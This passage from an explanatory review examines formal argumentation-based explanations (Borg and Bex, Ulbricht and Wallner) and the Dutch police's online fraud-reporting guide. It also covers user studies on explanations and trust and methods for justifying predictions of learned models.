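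Borg and Bex prove that the two explanations can have nothing in common only if nothing attacks the fact, or if the fact does not attack the foil even indirectly. They consider the resulting pair less meaningful because it only puts two separate explanations side by side. That seems too harsh in the simple case where A attacks B and nothing attacks A. The pair is then ⟨∅, {A}⟩, which completely answers the question because it shows that A faces no objection and is itself the objection to B.

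Users often don't state the foil. Borg and Bex propose that the system then use all the direct attackers of the fact as the foil, which it can read from the framework. They see this as an advantage of argumentation over other kinds of AI, where finding the foil is difficult. But a direct attacker may not be the alternative the user has in mind. In the ASPIC+ version of the example, B's conclusion is only that the rule used in A does not apply, whereas the user may be comparing A's conclusion with a different one. Borg and Bex acknowledge that the right foil varies by application. For a loan decision it may be the opposite answer, and for a medical diagnosis it may be any of several other diseases.

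The 2024 paper lists contrastiveness as future work and does not adapt the definition to its separate explanations for each extension. A natural adaptation would be to choose one extension and compare the explanations for fact and foil within it. This would avoid mixing reasons from incompatible scenarios.

### Explanations that survive missing arguments

A sufficient set in Borg and Bex's sense has to counter every attack on its own members. Ulbricht and Wallner, in *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, drop this requirement and instead require that the explanation still hold when other arguments are deleted. Deleting some arguments and keeping all the attacks between the rest gives a subframework. A set is a strong explanation of an argument if, in every subframework that contains the whole set, some extension contains the argument.

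Their example is a debate in 2020 about whether to hold a conference online:

- *e*: It should be online, to avoid spreading infection.
- *d*: Online is not the same as meeting in person.
- *c*: That would normally be a good objection, but not in 2020.
- *b*: Both of these views are wrong, because flying damages the environment.
- *a*: This small research community has little effect on the climate.

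Suppose *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks both *c* and *d*, *c* attacks *d*, and *d* attacks *e*. The only admissible set containing *e* is {*a*, *c*, *e*}, since *c* needs *a* to defend it against *b*. But {*c*, *e*} is a strong explanation of *e*, because *e* is accepted whether or not *a*, *b* and *d* are present. If *b* is absent, *c* defeats *d*. If *b* is present without *a*, *b* defeats both *c* and *d*. If *a* and *b* are both present, *a* defeats *b*, and *c* defeats *d*. Under Borg and Bex's definition, however, a sufficient set for *e* must include *a*.

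Every sufficient set, together with the argument it explains, is also a strong explanation under admissible semantics, because deleting arguments outside an admissible set leaves it admissible. The converse is false, as the debate shows. The two approaches agree in the six-argument example, where the minimal strong explanations of A are {A, C} and {A, E}.

Ulbricht and Wallner show that this extra brevity has a drawback, since even a minimal strong explanation can contain arguments that attack each other. This happens because some of its arguments are needed only when a certain other argument is present, and others only when that argument is absent. A user could not accept all the reasons in such an explanation at once, which was also the problem with the merged explanations of 2021.

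Strong explanations are also hard to check. One can test in polynomial time whether a set is sufficient in Borg and Bex's sense, by looking at the attacks on it and from it. Checking a strong explanation requires considering every subframework, and the number of subframeworks grows exponentially. Ulbricht and Wallner prove that this task is coNP-complete for grounded semantics. For admissible, complete, preferred and stable semantics, it is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists generally believe to be harder. However, if an argument is in the grounded extension, that extension is itself a strong explanation, and one can compute it in polynomial time.

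Borg and Bex object that subframeworks do not reflect how arguments are built. In the ASPIC+ version of the six-argument example, B combines D and F, so a framework that contains B but lacks D cannot arise. The objection is sound, but it also applies to their own deletion test for non-acceptance, which removes D and leaves B in place. The result here is the same, since A also becomes accepted when B is removed along with D. In a structured system, it would be safer to delete a premise or rule, rebuild the arguments, and check whether the conclusion changes.

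## Use at the Dutch police and tests with people

The Dutch police were receiving about 42,000 reports a year of fraud in online buying and selling when they launched the *slimme keuzehulp* (Smart Choice Guide), an online guide for victims of internet fraud. In about 10,000 of these reports, an officer who studied the report found no crime, according to Security Management's *Hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*. The guide is meant to sort out such cases before an officer has to read them. The police developed it with Utrecht University, and its reasoning is based on a variant of ASPIC+.

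In *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police*, Borg and Bex (2021) report that the police use several applications based on argumentation, with analysts and citizens as possible users, and show how their basic framework could explain the applications' conclusions. Another of these applications collects information about a web shop and classifies the shop as genuine or fake.

### How the fraud guide works

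According to the *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the system takes as input a citizen's report, which includes a description of the events in the citizen's own words. It extracts basic facts from the report, such as whether the citizen has paid, and asks the citizen to confirm them. It then applies legal rules to work out whether the case could be fraud, and asks about missing facts. Finally, it advises the citizen either to continue with the report or to do something else, such as contact a legal help desk.

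Citizens can ignore the advice, and the police process every report regardless of it. Citizens can also decline the guide at the start or switch to the ordinary form at any step, as Medemblik Actueel reported at the launch. Wrong advice therefore cannot block a report, but it could still discourage a real victim from filing one.

The register cites Daphne Odekerken's doctoral thesis, *Arguing with incomplete information*, for the proof that the method is correct. Odekerken's page at Utrecht University describes three tasks for such a system: drawing a provisional conclusion from the facts it has, checking whether further information could change that conclusion, and, if so, identifying which information is worth asking for. For example, if every rule for fraud requires the buyer to have paid, the questions can stop once a buyer says they have not paid, because no other answer can lead to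 a verdict of fraud. Most of these problems are very hard in the worst case, but algorithms, some of them approximate, can solve them in reasonable time.

The guide has been in use since September 2019, and the register still listed it as in use when the police entry was last updated on 17 November 2025. This is unusual for formal argumentation, which *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) describes as a young technology that typically has no large-scale applications yet.

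But a system can use argumentation without using Borg and Bex's explanations. According to the register, the guide can explain which legal rules led to a question and why another question is unnecessary. Borg and Bex instead define explanations for conclusions. They illustrate these with a worked example and do not report on the live system.

### A fraud case explained in three ways

The example in Borg and Bex (2024) starts from Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, under which it is fraud to take money or goods from someone by means such as false contact details or deceptive tricks. Borg and Bex turn this into nine defeasible rules, which they describe as only inspired by the law. The rules of the real application are slightly different. Together, the nine rules allow three arguments for fraud, all of which require that the buyer paid:

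- The product arrived but seems fake.
- Nothing arrived, and the seller gave no contact details.
- Nothing arrived, and the seller gave false contact details.

There are also three arguments against fraud: that the buyer did not pay, that the buyer paid and the product does not seem fake, and that the buyer paid and is still waiting for a seller whose contact details are correct.

The facts come from five yes-or-no questions: whether the buyer paid, whether the seller delivered, whether the product seems fake, whether the seller gave contact details, and whether those details were false. Borg and Bex put both answers to every question into the knowledge base, which produces 20 arguments. There are 32 ways to choose one answer to each question. In three of them the rules still support both verdicts, so there are 35 preferred extensions, 10 with an argument for fraud and 25 with an argument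 against it.

In one extension, the buyer paid, the product arrived but seems fake, and the seller gave correct contact details. This extension contains seven arguments, five of which make up the basic explanation of the fraud verdict: four premises and the argument for fraud itself, which counts as its own defender because it attacks the arguments against fraud. The three kinds of explanation compare as follows when the system shows only premises.

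| Explanation of the fraud verdict | Premises shown | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | buyer paid, product arrived, product seems fake, seller gave contact details | 4 |
| Smallest sufficient set for this argument | buyer paid, product arrived, product seems fake | 3 |
| Necessary for any fraud verdict | buyer paid | 1 |

The fourth premise in the basic explanation, that the seller gave contact details, is odd and would probably baffle a citizen, because it is no reason to think that a fake product is fraud. The premise attacks the claim that the seller gave no details. That claim attacks the argument that the details were false, which attacks the argument that the package may still arrive, which attacks the verdict of fraud. The explanation includes the premise because this chain has an even number of attacks, which makes the premise a defender of the verdict.

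Minimality does not remove this premise, but sufficiency does. Borg and Bex list the same four premises in a subset-minimal explanation, and the only size-minimal explanation of fraud concerns a different story, in which nothing arrived and the seller gave no details. Across all the scenarios, there are 10 basic explanations for fraud but two smallest sufficient sets, and 26 basic explanations against fraud but one smallest sufficient set.

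Part of this reduction comes from keeping only the smallest sets. The story about false contact details is a complete reason for a fraud verdict, but it needs four premises, so it disappears from the list of sufficient explanations. Borg and Bex criticise size-minimality for missing explanations in this way. The story would stay on the list if sufficient sets only had to be subset-minimal.

The contradictory knowledge base also makes the problem look harder than it would be for one complaint. If the system has only this buyer's five answers, no argument attacks any other, so the basic set of defenders is empty. The premises of the fraud argument are then the three in the middle row of the table, and all three are necessary for the verdict in this buyer's case. "The buyer paid" is the only premise that is necessary across all possible complaints, which is useful to someone checking the rules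 but of little use to this buyer.

The word "sufficient" can mislead, as a second complaint shows. Suppose a buyer paid, received nothing and had no contact details for the seller. These facts form the other smallest sufficient set for fraud. But suppose the buyer also answers "no" when asked whether the product seems fake, which is natural when no product arrived. The rules then also support the opposite verdict. The system can defend either conclusion, and a skeptical reasoner accepts neither. An explanation that shows only the sufficient set for fraud would hide this conflict.

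The definitions can be applied to a rule base that resembles a real one, and working through the results can expose a badly drafted rule. But nobody outside the research read these explanations. Borg and Bex suggest showing argument labels to analysts, who know what the labels mean, and premises to citizens, who supplied them. That is a sensible guess, but it needs testing with both groups.

### Which arguments people choose

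The closest test so far comes from Roos Scheffers, whose master's thesis Bex supervised. In *Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study* (Scheffers, 2023), 127 participants gave explanations for scenarios, and Scheffers compared these with the explanations that formal definitions of relevance would produce. Participants preferred small explanations consisting of direct defenders. Scheffers warns that the difficulty of the task may have affected the results. People who find a graph hard to follow may stop at the nearest defender because it is the easiest to find.

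In *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, Scheffers, Bex and Borg (2024) asked participants to select arguments from a framework to explain another argument in it. They compared the selections with Fan and Toni's related admissibility, which allows indirect defence, and with a definition that allows only direct defence. They found both definitions cognitively plausible.

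This bears on Borg and Bex's framework because the framework includes Fan and Toni's explanations as a special case. The preference for direct defenders also gives some support to the setting of 𝔻 that excludes indirect ones. But the participants produced explanations and did not use them. Someone may choose the arguments that a formal definition specifies and still not understand a system's decision when a computer presents those arguments. The 2023 thesis also left explanations of non-acceptance to future work, although a citizen whose complaint is rejected needs that kind.

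Scheffers has since become a doctoral candidate in Utrecht University's Responsible AI group. The 2024 study is the only publication listed on the university's page *R.J. (Roos) Scheffers MSc*.

### Explanations and trust

Borg and Bex wrote in 2020 that a good explanation should lead its receiver to understand the decision and trust the system. Bex co-authored two experiments that measured trust in a mock version of the fraud guide. In *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues asked participants to report an online fraud through the mock system. Everyone received the same recommendation, followed by an explanation that varied at random, and then decided whether to file the report.

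The first experiment, with 717 participants, compared explanations of the procedure, of the reasons for the recommendation, and of both. Any explanation raised trust considerably, and the type made little difference. The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, added advice on what the citizen could do instead, which had a small but real effect.

The journal article on these experiments, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), reports that explanations also made people more likely to follow the recommendation. It suggests that citizens may respond to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation says. If that is right, the experiments give no reason to prefer a carefully selected set of arguments to a vaguer text.

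ALGOPOL's *Increasing trust in the police* (2021), an earlier news item from the research project behind the experiments, was more favourable to specific reasons. In it, Esther Nieuwenhuizen reported that giving the reasons for a decision had a substantial effect on trust, while describing the procedure had only a small one. At the request of the police, Nieuwenhuizen then rewrote every message in the live guide that advised against filing a report. The new messages gave specific reasons, such as that the police system listed the web shop as trustworthy, or that the buyer had not waited long enough. A researcher therefore worded these reasons, rather than an algorithm that selects arguments.

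According to the same news item, 72% of the people whom the guide advised not to file a report filed one anyway before the rewrite. In the experiment, only 9.4% did so after reading the reasons. The comparison is weak because the first figure covers people who believed a seller had cheated them, while the second covers participants in a simulation. The news item has no figure for the live guide after the rewrite, but ALGOPOL expected results in the following months.

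A more basic problem with using trust as the measure is that an explanation that persuades people to follow advice helps only if the advice is right. Since all participants saw the same recommendation, the experiments could not show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Research on predictive policing has begun to treat this as the goal. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) examines whether explanations make trust more appropriate, which is a better question than whether they increase it. Explanations can also do harm. They persuaded users to follow incorrect recommendations in an earlier experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, which Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen discuss in *Just Like I Thought*.

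Police officers reacted differently from citizens. Selten and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with a mock algorithm and 124 street-level officers (Selten, 2021). The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and the study found no effect of explanations on their trust. This is partly reassuring, since officers who rely on their own judgment can correct a faulty system. But a mistaken officer may also disregard a correct recommendation, even when it comes with an explanation.

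In a much smaller test, for the student thesis *Taking down malicious webshops*, three analysts who investigate web shops at the internet fraud centre tried a demonstration interface on real shops. The thesis reports that following usability guidelines made the interface easier to use. A test with three participants can reveal problems in a design but cannot show how well analysts in general would understand it. The Dutch research organisation TNO has also studied how understandable and usable the fraud guide is, and the police followed its recommendations on language and design, according to the Algorithm Register.

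None of these studies tested whether explanations generated by Borg and Bex's definitions help people understand a decision better or contest it more successfully. In 2024, Borg and Bex still listed a user study with citizens and police analysts as future work, and no results from one seem to have been published.

### Systems that learn from data

Most AI now in use learns its behaviour from data and contains no arguments for Borg and Bex's definitions to select. This is a serious objection, and a successful user study would not answer it.

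One answer is the hybrid design Bex recommends, which limits what the learned part does. The police reporting system follows this design, according to Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. F.J. (Floris) Bex*. If the fraud guide wrongly extracts from a citizen's story that they have not paid, the citizen can correct this when asked to confirm it. The mistake remains unexplained, but it need not affect the advice. This works well when the user knows the facts, as a buyer does, but less well when the system makes a judgment the user cannot check.

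Another answer is to build arguments around an existing model, as Jowan van Lente did in a master's thesis supervised by Borg and Bex. The method in *Everyday Argumentative Explanations for AI* (van Lente, 2022) turns each combination of a feature and an outcome into an argument, such as "this mushroom has a foul odour, so it is poisonous". The argument's strength is the proportion of cases with that feature that have that outcome. To explain one prediction, the method selects the strongest arguments that apply to the case. One argument attacks another if it supports a different outcome and is at least as strong. The grounded extension then gives a prediction to compare with the model's.

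Van Lente tested the method on four datasets and four types of model, and its predictions agreed with the models' in 95% of cases on average. In the thesis, Van Lente evaluated the explanations against a list of properties that everyday explanations should have, but did not test them on users.

An explanation can match a neural network's outcome without matching how the network reached it. Under van Lente's definition of attack, the strongest argument defeats every argument for a different outcome, so the most predictive feature decides the result unless there is a tie. The network may reach the same outcome by combining many features. The explanation would then accurately describe the pattern in the network's predictions but be wrong about how it produced this particular prediction.

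Joeri Peters, Bex and Henry Prakken instead take their reasons from past cases. In papers that Utrecht University's *Publications Policelab AI* lists for 2022, 2023 and 2024, they develop what they call a fortiori case-based argumentation. It treats the labelled examples in a dataset as precedents, the way a lawyer treats earlier judgments. Suppose a model predicts that a web shop is fraudulent. The justification begins by citing a similar shop that was fraudulent. If the new shop is at least as suspicious in every respect, the precedent supports the prediction a fortiori (with even greater force).

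Usually some differences between the shops support the prediction and others count against it. The new shop may be younger than the earlier one, which makes it more suspicious, but it may also display a genuine business address. An opponent can point to the address or cite a similar shop that turned out to be honest. The defender can reply that the shop's age outweighs the address, or that the honest shop differs in an important way. The prediction is justified if the defender can answer every objection.

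Real datasets often contain similar cases with different outcomes, so there is nearly always a precedent for either side. To address this, the 2022 paper considers how authoritative a precedent is, which depends on how far other cases support it. The 2024 paper adds arguments based on rules about the domain.

The method is "model-agnostic", which means it uses the model's prediction but not its inner workings, so it does not show how the model decided. Two models that make the same prediction for unrelated reasons therefore get the same justification, and a wrong prediction can get a plausible one if a suitable precedent exists. Peters, Bex and Prakken rightly call the results justifications. By Bex and Walton's test, they are arguments that the prediction is correct, not explanations of where it came from. They could still help someone who wants to contest a decision, because that person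 can challenge a precedent in a way they cannot challenge a bare probability.

Other work at the police lab does try to follow the model's own process. Utrecht University's *Responsible and transparent AI* describes research that aims to identify which words or sentences in a document led a text classifier to its result. Such an explanation may be more faithful to the model than a precedent, but it gives a citizen less to argue with, since a list of influential words doesn't include the reasons they should matter in law.

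Language models make both needs more pressing. One project at the lab, described in Utrecht University's *Data-driven police work*, aims to use language models and graph neural networks to turn the knowledge in a machine learning model into arguments. The description includes no results. If the project succeeds, Borg and Bex's definitions could be used to explain any conclusion drawn from those arguments, but they can't show whether the arguments match what the original model had learned.
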